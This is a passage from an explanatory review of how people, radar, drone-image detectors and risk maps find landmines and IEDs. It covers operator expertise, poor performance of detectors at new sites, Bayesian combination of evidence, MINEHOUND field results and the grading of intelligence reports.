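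Hancock could not say whether the course, the volunteers or the detector was at fault. The best clue comes from an engineer at the manufacturer, which regarded him as an expert with the device. He searched two of the lanes, found all 78 objects, identified all 18 mines and correctly rejected 59 of the 60 pieces of scrap. He was only one man, and he knew the detector far better than any soldier could be expected to. Still, his score makes it unlikely that the detector was the main obstacle in those lanes.

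### A missing comparison

Both PSS-14 studies tested trainees, so they show that a certificate guarantees little but don't measure the effect of years of practice. The U.S. Army Environmental Command's *Operator Influence on Unexploded Ordnance Detection Performance* describes the Army's attempt to measure that effect for unexploded ordnance. Researchers finished testing two groups, novices and experts, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in late 2005. The novices had just completed the same basic course in Texas. The experts had either reached the highest grade of civilian ordnance technician or completed military EOD school, and typically had at least five years in the field.

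The design was better than most in this area. It recorded false alarms as well as detections, and a laser system tracked how each person moved the instrument. Stress and hearing tests could have helped explain differences between individuals. The Army planned to analyse the data in early 2006, but no results appear to have been published, and the fact sheet, dated June 2011, still describes the analysis as a future task. *Final Report for the Evaluation of Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Detection Technology* (Teefy, 2007) compares in detail the equipment tested at the Army's sites, and mentions operator skill as one factor that could obscure a system's true merit.

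### When recognition works

The psychologist Gary Klein has shown that experts in dangerous jobs often rely on pattern-matching and do well, although Bundy presents it as a weakness. In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders usually described thinking of one option and acting on it, whereas the researchers had expected them to weigh up at least two.

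Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. A commander sees that a fire resembles a kind he has dealt with before. This gives him a sense of which signs matter, what should happen next and which action usually works. He then imagines carrying out the action, and if he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or tries another. If the fire does not behave as he expected, he reconsiders what kind of fire it is. Both checks can catch mistakes. The technicians in Bundy's study often seem to have made the first match without checking it. An expert following Klein's model would have noticed that the other components did not fit.

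Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors in intuitive judgement, was more sceptical of experts than Klein. The two spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reached much the same view. Intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that observable signs are reliably connected to what happens next. The person also needs long practice in that environment, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those connections. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players never know which card is coming, but the odds are stable and a good player learns them. Long-range political forecasters have no such stable pattern to learn, however long they practise.

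Kahneman and Klein also agree that a person's confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. They add that a professional may have real expertise in some parts of a job and none in others. A bomb technician could have excellent judgement about how to approach a device and poor judgement about its electronics, and feel equally sure of both.

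### Why the minefield taught more

The training lanes where Staszewski's soldiers improved so much with the older PSS-12 met both conditions. Factories make mines to fixed designs, so two mines of the same model produce similar patterns of sound in similar soil. The soldiers also got immediate feedback, because the instructors knew where every target lay.

The PSS-14 trainees practised in a similar environment but with less complete feedback, and what they learned matches what their instructors corrected. In Hancock's course, a volunteer who missed a mine in practice had to search that stretch again, but the procedure included no such correction for calling scrap a mine. By the end, volunteers missed few mines and rejected little of the scrap. Kahneman and Klein's second condition would predict this result, but the result does not prove that feedback made the difference, because the volunteers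 also had good reason to be cautious.

Bundy's technicians were worse off on both counts. Electronic components are regular, but a bomb-maker can choose from thousands of them and change the choice at any time. Bundy observes that technicians would have to see thousands of examples to recognise them all, while initial training shows them a handful. Feedback from real incidents is probably poor as well. A technician who misidentifies a device but disables it safely may believe the identification was right unless a laboratory later reports what the device was. Twenty years of such incidents could make someone more confident but no more accurate. Bundy did not measure how much feedback his participants had received, so this explanation remains untested. It would also be unnecessary if experience did help but his scoring failed to show it.

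If technicians cannot rely on recognition for a new device, they need another way to reason about it. *IMAS Levels of EOD & IEDD Qualifications* (2023), on the international qualifications for disposal work, treats experience as extremely important but argues that technicians also need theory to make sound decisions in unfamiliar situations. Bundy also wants training, which now concentrates on tools, to teach deductive reasoning. Standing Well Back warns against fixed decision trees, because incidents involve too many variables and such schemes "invariably" fail in the field. These views are compatible, since deliberate reasoning does not have to follow a fixed tree. But Bundy's own results offer little support for teaching theory or deductive reasoning. His participants reasoned deliberately too rarely to show whether it helped, and those who had studied electronic theory scored no higher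 than those who had not.

A route-clearance crew's intuitions probably fall between these cases. The crew may know its road well, but it gets much better feedback on its suspicions than on the bombs it misses. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, an experienced driver's feeling that something is wrong with a culvert is more reliable than the driver's feeling that the road is clear.

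## How well do automated detectors and risk maps perform outside the laboratory?

Bomb technicians seldom learn whether they identified a device correctly, whereas developers of automated detectors know what lies at their test sites and can train the software on thousands of labelled examples. But those examples come from particular places, and a detector may do much worse on ground that looks different. Several research groups have measured this drop in performance by testing detectors and risk maps in new places.

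### Radar on roads and in test lanes

Vehicle-mounted radar has the longest record. Rosen compared two radars. One found nearly all the targets and the other about 40%, at a false-alarm rate that works out to about three per kilometre on a lane three metres wide. Rosen notes that schedules rarely allowed side-by-side tests of competing radars, so differences in soil or targets may explain part of the gap.

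The Husky's radar passed an assessment in Afghanistan but gave more false alarms there than in American tests. Rosen does not say how large the increase was, and when he wrote, the Institute for Defense Analyses was still trying to find out why it had happened.

Soil could cause such a gap because engineers choose a threshold that suits the scores from earlier tests. If the soil on a new road weakens the echo from a buried object, the object's score can drop below that threshold and the system gives no alert. Stones, roots or rubbish that were rare at the test site can also push the scores of harmless ground above the threshold, causing false alarms.

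The mix of targets also affects the probability of detection (PD), which is an average over the targets present. Suppose a radar finds 95% of one type of device and 50% of another in the same soil. Its PD is 86% if four-fifths of the devices are the easier type, but 59% if four-fifths are the harder type.

*Standardized Down-Looking Ground-Penetrating Radar (DLGPR) Data Collections* (Talbott, Rosen and Koehn, 2018) describes a 2016 experiment in which a team buried the same kinds of target, in the same layout and at the same depths, in nine lanes at four sites across Australia, then drove the same radar over each lane. Most of the targets contained little or no metal, because the team wanted a hard test. The system found 95 to 100% of the targets in the good lanes, 60 to 75% in the average lanes, and only 25 to 35% in the poor lanes. Two of the four sites had both a good lane and a poor one.

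The worst lane's results were poor because the targets' scores had dropped until they overlapped with those of harmless ground, not because false alarms had unusually high scores. With the same threshold in both lanes, the system found every example of one target in the best lane but just over 60% in the worst, where it also gave more false alarms. A crew that had set its threshold in the best lane would have had no reason to expect such a decline.

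Talbott and colleagues also looked for a way to warn the operator when detection was likely to be poor. Lanes with more noise in one part of the radar signal had lower detection rates, and a straight line fitted to the nine lanes predicted each lane's highest PD to within about 10%. They sketched a display that would turn green, yellow or red as the vehicle moved. For a crew, this could be more useful than a slightly better algorithm, because it would show when a lack of alarms is poor evidence that the road is safe. However, the researchers tested the line on the same nine lanes they had fitted it to, and they wanted data from other sites before relying on it.

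### People reading radar images

A person can also judge the radar image directly. The evidence that people did this well was anecdotal until Throckmorton, Torrione and colleagues (2004) tested it at Duke University in *The efficacy of human observation for discrimination and feature identification of targets*. They trained students to recognise landmines in radar data. In a blind test, the students then judged whether each response from a mine, clutter or empty ground was a mine or a false alarm. The researchers compared the students' scores with those of two algorithms under development for the same radar. They also asked the students which image features had led to each decision, hoping to build the most useful ones into a new algorithm.

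The study's abstract does not report whether the students or the algorithms did better. Even a clear result would cover only part of a searcher's job, because the students judged responses that somebody had already picked out. A Husky driver has to notice a response in a moving image, perhaps after hours without one.

There may also be a limit to how much a person or an algorithm can learn from such images. Talbott and colleagues note that targets and clutter have similar sizes and shapes in the radar data. They expected further improvements in the algorithms to be marginal at best, which is partly why they turned to measuring the ground.

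### Drone cameras at an unfamiliar site

Much current research uses drones with ordinary colour cameras, which are cheap and can cover a field without anyone walking on it, but can find only what is visible on the surface. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compares nine kinds of sensor over a field that researchers had seeded with test items. Colour images had the highest detection rate for surface items, 94.8%, although only 45.4% of the targets were distinctive enough to identify. Radar detected 55.6% of buried plastic targets from a cart and 18.2% from a drone. The study graded detections by how clearly each target stood out in the data, so software that has to raise an alarm by itself could do worse.

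Karwandyar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, tested such software at Binghamton University. They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used object-detection program, to find the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft and other launchers scatter over wide areas. One version was trained only on images of mines, and the other also on photographs of everyday objects. They then ran both on a separate collection of photographs showing an inert mine and 3D-printed replicas.

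The table gives the results for the two versions, as reported in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Precision means positive predictive value, and recall means probability of detection.

| Training images | Precision, familiar images | Precision, new images | Recall, familiar images | Recall, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | 57% | 74% | 93% | 24% |
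| Mines and everyday objects | 94% | 80% | 85% | 14% |

Both versions missed more than three-quarters of the mines in the new photographs. Their alarms were still usually right, so a searcher would have good reason to act on an alarm but almost no reason to assume that an area without alarms was clear. The version trained only on mines found fewer of them than before, but a larger share of its alarms were correct, as happens when someone raises a detector's threshold. Mines in the new photographs may have received lower scores. If so, lowering the threshold would find some of the missed mines but also produce more false alarms.

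Thomas Pingel, the paper's corresponding author, told Rock-Torcivia that it is easy to get results of 80 or 90% when a detector isn't tested on separately collected images. Medical software has a similar problem. Rock-Torcivia cites a review in which 81% of 86 radiology algorithms were less accurate on external data.

The replicas may make the test a little too easy, since the software did slightly better on them than on the real inert mine. The researchers suggest that the paint did not match perfectly, or that the software had learned to detect a letter cut into real mines to mark them as training devices.

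The importance of the low recall depends on how the method is used. Karwandyar told Binghamton University (2026) that it is a first pass to determine whether an area might be hazardous, and for that purpose one detection may be enough. If a field holds ten mines and the software has an independent 24% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 94% of the time. With a 14% chance for each mine, that falls to 78%. But the same grass or poor light could hide all ten, so the real chances are probably lower. In a field with only two mines, even a 24% chance for each would lead to at least one detection only 42% of the time. The method could therefore help to locate a dense minefield, but finding no mines would not justify declaring a field clear. Alex Nikulin, another of the researchers, told the university that "we know this will work in the context of the field", but these results do not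 support that much confidence.

A larger comparison found that the loss depends heavily on the choice of detector. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors from nine families on photographs of two kinds of imitation mine in Italy, then tested each on other photographs from Italy and on photographs from the United States. Their main score, mean average precision, combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and counts a detection as correct only if the detector's box fits the mine closely enough.

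All 35 detectors scored lower on the American photographs than on the Italian ones. The average for the five sizes of the popular detector YOLOv8 fell from 87.5% to 42.9%. A small version of YOLOv12 had the highest score on the Italian photographs, 90.8%, but most detectors in the YOLO family scored below about 53% on the American ones. RF-DETR-Large, a slower detector of a different design, fell only from 88.0% to 79.9%. A demining group that chose its software by the Italian results would probably have bought the wrong detector. Even RF-DETR-Large found only 67.5% of the mines in the American photographs, using a threshold that the researchers had chosen on Italian ones.

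The 4,436 American photographs contain 3,856 labelled mines. In a real survey, most photographs would show no mine, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Faulty labels can lower a detector's score for reasons unrelated to the detector. Lekhak and colleagues checked the dataset's original labels and found missing mines, badly placed boxes and, in the American photographs, the names of the two mine types reversed. Correcting the reversed names alone raised the average score on the American photographs from 10.1% to 35.0% for detectors trained on the old labels. On the Italian photographs, where the terrain was like that in the training photographs, one set of detections scored 43.0% against the old labels and 87.5% against the corrected ones.

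### Drone surveys in Ukraine

Survey teams in Ukraine already use drones on a large scale. Norwegian People's Aid surveyed over 1.1 billion square metres there between 2022 and 2025 and identified more than 51 million, or about 5%, as hazardous, according to its paper *Quantifying the Impact of AI augmented Drone Imagery Analysis*. By the end of March 2026, the organisation had released nearly 24 million square metres of hazardous land, removing about 3,400 mines and other explosive items. That is roughly one item per 7,000 square metres, so even on this land most close-up photographs would have shown nothing dangerous.

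The organisation also ran an 18-month field study of Safe Pro Group's image-analysis software. Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reports that productivity rose by over 800% and the cost per hectare halved. These measured results cover speed and cost, but not whether the faster team overlooks more than a slower one would. A team that surveys nine times as much land will probably find more minefields in a year, even if it overlooks something in each field.

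To measure a detection rate, testers need to know where every target is. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up such a trial area in central Ukraine in May 2024, where seven organisations tested different combinations of drones, sensors and software (Crowther and Shepel, 2024). UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* says the systems were good at detecting metal objects but needed further testing. Safe Pro's developers describe a similar UN demonstration in IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine is riddled with land mines, drones and AI can help*. They had 72 hours to search 25 hectares for 50 to 100 inert items, which is at most one item per 2,500 square metres. This is much closer to field conditions than a set of photographs that nearly all contain a mine.

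Developers' claims often describe a system's speed or automation rather than how reliably it finds mines. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI Drone for Mine Detection* reports that a drone from the Ukrainian company UADamage can survey up to 10,000 square metres a day, and that the company's products detect mines "without human intervention". The area surveyed does not show how many mines the drone misses. UADamage also helped to organise a competition to train algorithms on drone images, and UNDP's *AI for demining* says the benefits of those tools are expected "once operationalized". The British Army's drone detector is also at the trial stage, and Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection* lists wet soil, vegetation and false positives among the difficulties it will face in the field.

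### How a risk map learns from past finds

A drone team still has to decide which fields to survey. Ukraine planned to use a digital platform to set its clearance priorities for 2026, starting with farmland, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's demining just got smarter* (2026). Researchers have also tried to use records of earlier incidents to predict where mines are.

Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *RELand*, built such a system for Colombia. They divided 15 municipalities in the department of Antioquia into cells 500 metres square. They labelled a cell as mined if deminers had confirmed a hazard or found mines there. They labelled the rest as clear, because the authorities had since declared all 15 municipalities free of mines. Only 1.6% of the cells were mined. They trained the software to predict these labels from 70 features of each cell, such as its terrain and its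 distance from roads, coca crops and past mine incidents.

Most mines lie near earlier incidents, so a model trained in the usual way tends to rely on that pattern. It raises false alarms around old incidents and misses mines far from any record. The researchers therefore separated the cases that fit the pattern from those that don't, and penalised the model during training if it did well on one group but badly on the other.

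Testing also needs care because neighbouring cells tend to be alike. If researchers hold back random cells for the test, the model has already trained on the cells next to them. Dulce Rubio and colleagues instead held back a whole municipality at a time. For a harder test, they trained the model on Antioquia and applied it to five municipalities in another department, Bolívar.

The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random mined cell above a random clear one, was 92.9% in Antioquia and 93.7% in the new department, Bolívar. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alarms are false, fell from 29.0% to 10.4%. Much of that fall comes from prevalence, since only 0.42% of the cells in Bolívar were mined. Whatever their cause, the extra false alarms mean more work for a demining team. An average of 132 clear cells, or about 33 square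 kilometres of land, ranked above each mined cell in Antioquia, compared with 247 cells, or about 62 square kilometres, in Bolívar.

The researchers also tested a simple model that used only the distance to the nearest past incident. RELand was clearly better in Antioquia, scoring 29.0% on the precision-recall measure against the simple model's 18.7%. In Bolívar the simple model scored 13.1%, slightly more than RELand's 10.4%, but it also ranked more clear cells above each mined one. Results varied so much among the five municipalities that neither difference is reliable. It remains unproven that RELand's 69 other features help in a new region.

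Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues (2024), in *Desk-AId*, made a similar map for Afghanistan from about 12,000 recorded hazard areas. They had no land confirmed as free of mines, so they treated points outside the recorded areas as safe. When they picked those points at random from the whole country, their first model had an F1 score of 0.9. (F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing would score about 0.5 here.) But many of the "safe" points were in remote country far from any known minefield. When they tested the same model on points between 50 metres and five kilometres from a recorded hazard, it scored only 0.49 to 0.57. The model could identify the kind of district that has minefields but was poor at locating the edges of a minefield.

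Adding nearby "safe" points to the training data improved the results. The team then tested the models on a 360-square-kilometre area left out of the training data. The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Another rated 71% of the land there as high or very high risk, which would give a commander little help in deciding where to begin. RELand's figures are much higher, but they don't prove that it is the better system, because it worked with larger cells in another country, and a whole municipality may contain many cells that are easy to rule out.

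### When old records mislead

An area with no recorded incidents may be safe, or nobody may have looked there or reported anything. This uncertainty affects how a map is scored as well as how it is trained. When one of the Afghan models assigned a high risk to land with no records, Cirillo and colleagues had to count that as an error, although the land could contain mines. RELand's training data are better in this respect because deminers had finished work in all 15 municipalities. But the teams had used the incident records to plan that work. If they searched less thoroughly where there were no records, they would have missed more of the mines there, and the records would seem more predictive than they are.

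In a pilot project in two Colombian municipalities, RELand's predictions broadly matched what experts expected, and residents of one municipality asked for priority to be given to two areas that the model had also rated as hazardous. The residents know the land, so their requests give the model some support. The experts' agreement is weaker support, because the experts and the model draw on many of the same records. Only clearance can show whether the mines are there, and Dulce Rubio and colleagues expected the first results within six months of writing their paper.

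Records can also list safe land as dangerous. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) reports that surveyors in Ukraine cancelled far more suspected cluster-munition areas in 2025 than before, after the national guidelines changed and officials became more willing to accept such decisions. In the training data for a model built on the earlier records, those areas would have been labelled dangerous.

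Even accurate records go out of date. In *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) argue that new munitions have made obsolete much of what clearance organisations learned over decades. Humanitarian teams have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous ones, because these are still mostly in contested areas. Risk maps and image detectors cannot be trained on finds that nobody has made yet. Experienced deminers face the same problem, but they can read a warning about a new weapon before anyone has collected enough images to train a detector.

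### Machines and people on the same task

The radar's detection rate of 95 to 100% in good Australian lanes is hardly comparable with the PD of 0.94 that Staszewski's soldiers reached with a metal detector, because the targets, ground and instruments were all different and Staszewski published no false-alarm rates. The Duke study avoided these problems by giving people and algorithms the same decision about the same kind of data, but it tested students rather than experienced operators.

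People may cope with new conditions better than automated detectors do. Eight of Staszewski's soldiers trained on imitation mines and then found 97% of the real mines on a gravel road at another base, while every image detector that Lekhak and colleagues tested lost accuracy in a new country. A soldier on unfamiliar ground can slow down and recheck a doubtful spot, whereas software uses the same threshold unless somebody changes it. But eight soldiers on one road are very little evidence, and finding a buried mine by sound is a different task from finding a visible one in a photograph.

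Neither study directly compares risk maps with people. Dulce Rubio and colleagues regard the simple model based on past incidents as a fair imitation of how planners work now, though real planners also interview residents and can ask why a path has fallen out of use. RELand's better results in Antioquia show that it can improve on that model, but nobody there asked experienced planners to rank the same cells.

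## How are ground signs, sensor readings and analysts' reports combined?

People usually use risk maps, trained visual inspection and detectors at different stages of a search. Each stage narrows the search to a smaller area, and often a different person collects the evidence. The searcher who finally reaches a suspicious spot sees the ground best but may know little about why anyone suspected it.

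### One field, step by step

A farmer might tell an official about an explosion that killed a cow beside a track some years ago. The farmer knows roughly where it happened and who else saw it, but unless the official asks for these details, everyone else may see only a one-line database entry.

An analyst in an office is probably the first person to use that line. Cirillo and colleagues call this stage desk assessment, and they designed their risk map of Afghanistan for it. The analyst, who knows the district's history but has not seen the field, compares reports, old records and maps, then decides which areas should be visited first. A risk map can help, though the Afghan one was poor at locating the edges of minefields.

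A survey team then visits to interview local people and perhaps fly a drone. GICHD recommends that this "non-technical" survey, like the desk work, come before any intrusive search. Suppose the team notices that farmers have ploughed every field along the track except one. *IED Indicators and Ground Sign Awareness Handbook* (Bray, Friedel and Robb, 2020) discusses a similar scene. The owner may keep the field for grazing or lack the means to farm it, or people may be afraid of what is in it. The handbook advises asking someone who would know, such as the person driving a tractor in the next field.

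The team then has to classify the field. In a sample survey report in GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, an area counts as a confirmed hazard only if team members have seen direct evidence of explosives there. Indirect evidence from a reliable source makes it a suspected hazard, so the farmer's story could at most make the field a suspected hazard. GICHD also allows staff to assume a device is present when several inconclusive signs together point to one, and suggests a technical survey to check the assumption before full clearance begins.

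In a technical survey, specialists enter the area with metal detectors or radar to look for proof of a hazard and find its boundaries. This takes far more effort per square kilometre than the earlier stages. Suppose a searcher sees disturbed soil beside a track, sweeps a detector over it and gets an alarm. The searcher can investigate the spot, mark it for someone else or move on.

A route-clearance crew may go through these last steps in seconds. *Asymmetric Attention* (Vowels, 2010), a US Army research review that also drew on interviews with soldiers, divides threat detection into attentiveness, recognition and action. It treats scanning the terrain and watching a computer display as separate kinds of task, but the driver of a Husky has to do both at once, after a briefing that someone else prepared.

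### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Evidence of different kinds becomes comparable if the searcher asks how much likelier each piece is where there is a device than where there is none. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one spot in a hundred along the track holds a device, so the odds before the search are 1 to 99. The searcher sees disturbed soil, which is ten times more likely where a device is present. This raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Then the detector sounds. It sounds at 90% of devices and 10% of harmless places, like the detector in the table in the first section, so an alarm is nine times more likely at a device. The odds rise to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. The alarm alone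 would have given a probability of only about 8%.

If the detector had given no alarm, the probability would have fallen from 9% to about 1%, roughly where it started. But that assumes the detector works as well on this track as it did in testing. The radar that Talbott and colleagues drove through their poor lanes in Australia found only about 30% of the targets. If this detector did no better, with the same false-alarm rate as before, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability only from 9% to 7%.

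The difference could change the decision. By the formula in the first section, if a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless stop, the searcher should investigate whenever the probability is above 2%. The searcher could therefore move on if the good detector stayed silent, but not if the poor one did. Marking the spot and going round it may be easier than digging, in which case even weaker evidence would justify it.

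Suppose headquarters had also sent a warning about this spot. The searcher might treat it as a third piece of evidence, again ten times more likely where a device is present. The odds would then be 900 to 99, or about 90%. But if the analyst wrote the warning after seeing the same disturbed soil in a drone image, the searcher has counted the soil twice, and the probability is still close to 48%. The warning might add a little, because a second person has judged the soil suspicious, but it should not multiply the odds by ten again.

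Searchers can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when a device is present and when it is absent. Two reports can fail this test even if neither was based on the other. For example, an informant may report men digging by a track and a drone image may show disturbed soil there, but a harmless repair would explain both.

### A scoring sheet for survey teams

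Few survey teams know how much more likely they are to hear a given account from a farmer if the land is mined than if it is not. Traditionally, the field operator decided whether to release land based on experience and conviction. Operators tended to be cautious because they took less personal risk by calling land suspect than by calling it free of mines.

*Non-technical Survey* (Larsson, Ekenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a spreadsheet that the Cambodian Mine Action Centre adopted to make these decisions more consistent. Each statement about a piece of land counts either for or against the presence of mines. It has a weight from 0 to 10 for its importance and a confidence value for the credibility of its source. A credible source always gets 10, and a doubtful one gets a lower value that the organisation sets in advance. The spreadsheet scales the weights so that they add up to 1,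 multiplies each by its confidence value, and subtracts the total against the presence of mines from the total for it. The result lies between −10 and 10, and thresholds convert it into a recommended next step, such as a level of technical survey or clearance.

For example, suppose a sheet had only three entries. A trusted military map shows mines (weight 9, confidence 10), a doubtful witness describes an accident (weight 6, confidence 5), and trusted neighbours say they have farmed the land safely (weight 5, confidence 10, against). The scaled weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the score is 4.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 3.5. If the team found the witness credible, the score would rise to 5.

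Adding weights is close to applying Bayes' rule, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. But the weights come from the judgement of the people who set them, not from a count of how often such statements proved right, and Larsson and colleagues think each country may need its own. Double counting is also a danger here, since three villagers who repeat the same story about a cow could look like three separate pieces of evidence. Larsson and colleagues list such dependencies among the problems they had yet to solve.

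All 13 of the centre's survey teams were using the spreadsheet when the article appeared, but the pilot was still under way and had not shown whether their decisions were more accurate. Using the spreadsheet had already led teams to look for evidence that land was not mined as well as evidence that it was, which Larsson and colleagues call a big change of mindset.

### When two sensors disagree

Sensors allow a more exact calculation because testers can count their errors. Suppose two sensors each have a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, and their errors are independent. A crew could act when either sensor sounds, or only when both do.

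If the crew acts on either alarm, it misses a device only when both sensors do. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the PD is 0.99. At a harmless place, the chance that neither sensor gives an alarm is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the false-alarm probability is 0.19. If the crew acts only when both sensors give an alarm, the PD is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the false-alarm probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table applies each rule to 1,000 places, 10 of which hold a device.

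| Rule | PD | False-alarm probability | Devices missed, on average | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Either sensor | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 188 | 5% |
| Both sensors | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 10 | 45% |

The rules differ only in what the crew does when the sensors disagree. With these numbers, an alarm from one sensor and silence from the other cancel out, so the probability of a device is the same as before the crew used either. That probability is 1% on an unremarkable stretch of road and 9% over disturbed soil, so a crew with a threshold of 2% would drive on in the first case but should stop in the second. Under a fixed rule for combining the sensors, the crew would do the same thing in both cases.

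Real sensors are seldom fully independent. If the second sensor made exactly the same errors as the first, it would add nothing under either rule. A metal detector and a radar respond to different properties, so their errors should overlap less than those of two metal detectors, but a large piece of scrap can set off both.

### Red chips and blue chips

The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, uses a detector called MINEHOUND that combines a metal detector and a radar. *Using MINEHOUND in Cambodia and Afghanistan* (Daniels, Braunstein and Nevard, 2014) describes the results. Daniels and Braunstein worked for the companies that make the detector, and Nevard worked for HALO.

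In Cambodia, a deminer with an ordinary metal detector first searches a strip of ground up to 30 metres long and puts a red wooden chip on the centre of every metal signal. A second check uses the MINEHOUND, which combines a metal detector with radar. Its operator confirms the position of each chip with the metal detector, then listens for a radar signal while passing the head over the spot from two angles. The operator leaves the red chip in place if the radar makes any sound at all, and replaces it with a blue one if it makes none. Deminers excavate slowly and carefully under the red chips, while a colleague digs quickly under the blue ones with an adapted brush cutter.

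The radar's results depend on how the operator sets it. Before work starts, the team buries two harmless copies of each kind of mine it expects, one level with the surface and one at the depth it has to clear to. The operator adjusts the radar until it responds to all of them with as few false alarms as possible. HALO's procedures require regular checks during the day because changes in soil temperature and moisture can alter the radar's performance.

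The table also includes a longer record from HSTAMIDS, another dual-sensor detector, developed in the programme that produced the US Army's AN/PSS-14. *The Detection Problem*, by Evans, Temple and Nelson, gives its results for Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo. A "careful dig" is an investigation of a metal signal that the radar did not rule out.

| Detector and place | Period | Metal signals | Ruled out by radar | Mines found | Careful digs per mine |
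|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINEHOUND, Cambodia | 2010–2013 | 661,890 | 92% | 845* | about 63 |
| MINEHOUND, Afghanistan | 2012–2013 | 197,044 | 99% | 6 | 321 |
| HSTAMIDS, three countries | 2006–2021 | 33.4 million | about 95% | 56,907 | 32 |

*Includes other explosive remnants of war.

In Cambodia, the radar spared deminers about 609,000 careful excavations. It gave a signal over roughly 8% of the harmless metal and, according to Daniels and colleagues, over every mine, so a signal was about 13 times as likely over a mine as over harmless metal. A red chip left in place after the radar check still had about a 1 in 63 chance of marking a mine or other explosive item, because there were 783 metal signals for each such item. In Afghanistan, the teams were looking for large anti-tank mines, so operators could set the radar to ignore nearly everything smaller.

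The work did not speed up in proportion to the drop in careful digs. Daniels and colleagues estimate that MINEHOUND raised the area cleared per deminer by 10 to 20% where there was little metal, and doubled it where there was a lot. They caution that the areas were not strictly comparable. The radar was also hard to use on some rough ground, and HALO could send the teams elsewhere.

These operators ruled out far more scrap than Hancock's AN/PSS-14 volunteers, who mistook about 80% of it for mines. Practice may explain part of the difference. In a 2004 trial in Thailand, which GICHD summarises, experienced HSTAMIDS operators correctly rejected 77% of the metal clutter they marked, while trainees rejected 67%. The experienced group also found 94% of the test mines, compared with 76% for operators using the local metal detector. At 20 minutes a dig, the experienced group's false alarms would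 have taken 61 hours to excavate instead of 319, though scanning took about four hours longer. The type of scrap probably matters too, since much of what deminers find in the field is small fragments that give no radar signal.

### Digging up what the radar dismissed

Using radar to dismiss metal signals means that both sensors must detect a mine, so the PD falls if the radar ever misses one. HALO avoids most of this risk by digging at the blue chips too. Its deminers dig wherever the metal detector signals and use the radar only to decide how carefully to dig. If an operator wrongly puts a blue chip on a mine, the person with the brush cutter is in danger, but the mine is unlikely to be left for a farmer to find.

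The digging also lets HALO check for the radar's misses as well as its false alarms, which searchers can seldom do. HALO introduced the fast digging in October 2010, after three months of collecting data in live minefields. Daniels and colleagues report no case in which the detector indicated clutter but the object was a mine. The Cambodian record is good evidence that the radar rarely misses mines, because if it missed one in 300, the chance of no errors in 845 finds would be only about 6%. The six mines in Afghanistan are much weaker evidence, since a radar that missed a third of all mines would still detect six in a row about 9% of the time. Neither record covers mines that the first metal detector failed to find.

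### Grading reports by source and content

Reports from local people can be as useful as a detector. Evans and colleagues quote Lieutenant General Michael Oates, then the outgoing head of the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation, who ranked local informants with dogs and the trained soldier's eye as the best bomb detectors. But informants can be mistaken or lie, so intelligence staff grade their reports.

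NATO grades reports using the Admiralty Code, which goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. A letter from A to E rates the reliability of the source, largely on its past record, and F means that nobody can judge it yet. A number from 1 to 5 rates how likely the content is to be true, and 6 means that nobody can judge it. An A3 report, for example, comes from a completely reliable source but is only possibly true, perhaps because the source is passing on a rumour. The NATO wording circulated by ETURWG, a working group on the representation of uncertainty, requires graders to consider the two ratings independently, since an unreliable informant may still have seen the bomb.

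A grade of 1 means that other sources have confirmed the content. If a drone analyst and a patrol both based their reports on the same patch of soil and the grader does not realise it, the grader could give the first report a 1 because of the second. The searcher would then count the soil twice, even with correct arithmetic. A grade of 5 means that the content contradicts earlier reports or the enemy's established behaviour, so a true report of a bomb on a road that attackers have always left alone could get a 5.

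Graders do not keep the two ratings as separate as the rules require. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which most reports received matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. They also describe a 1975 study by Samet in which US Army captains used the same grades first to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, and then to estimate probabilities. In about a third of cases, a captain's estimates did not support his choice.

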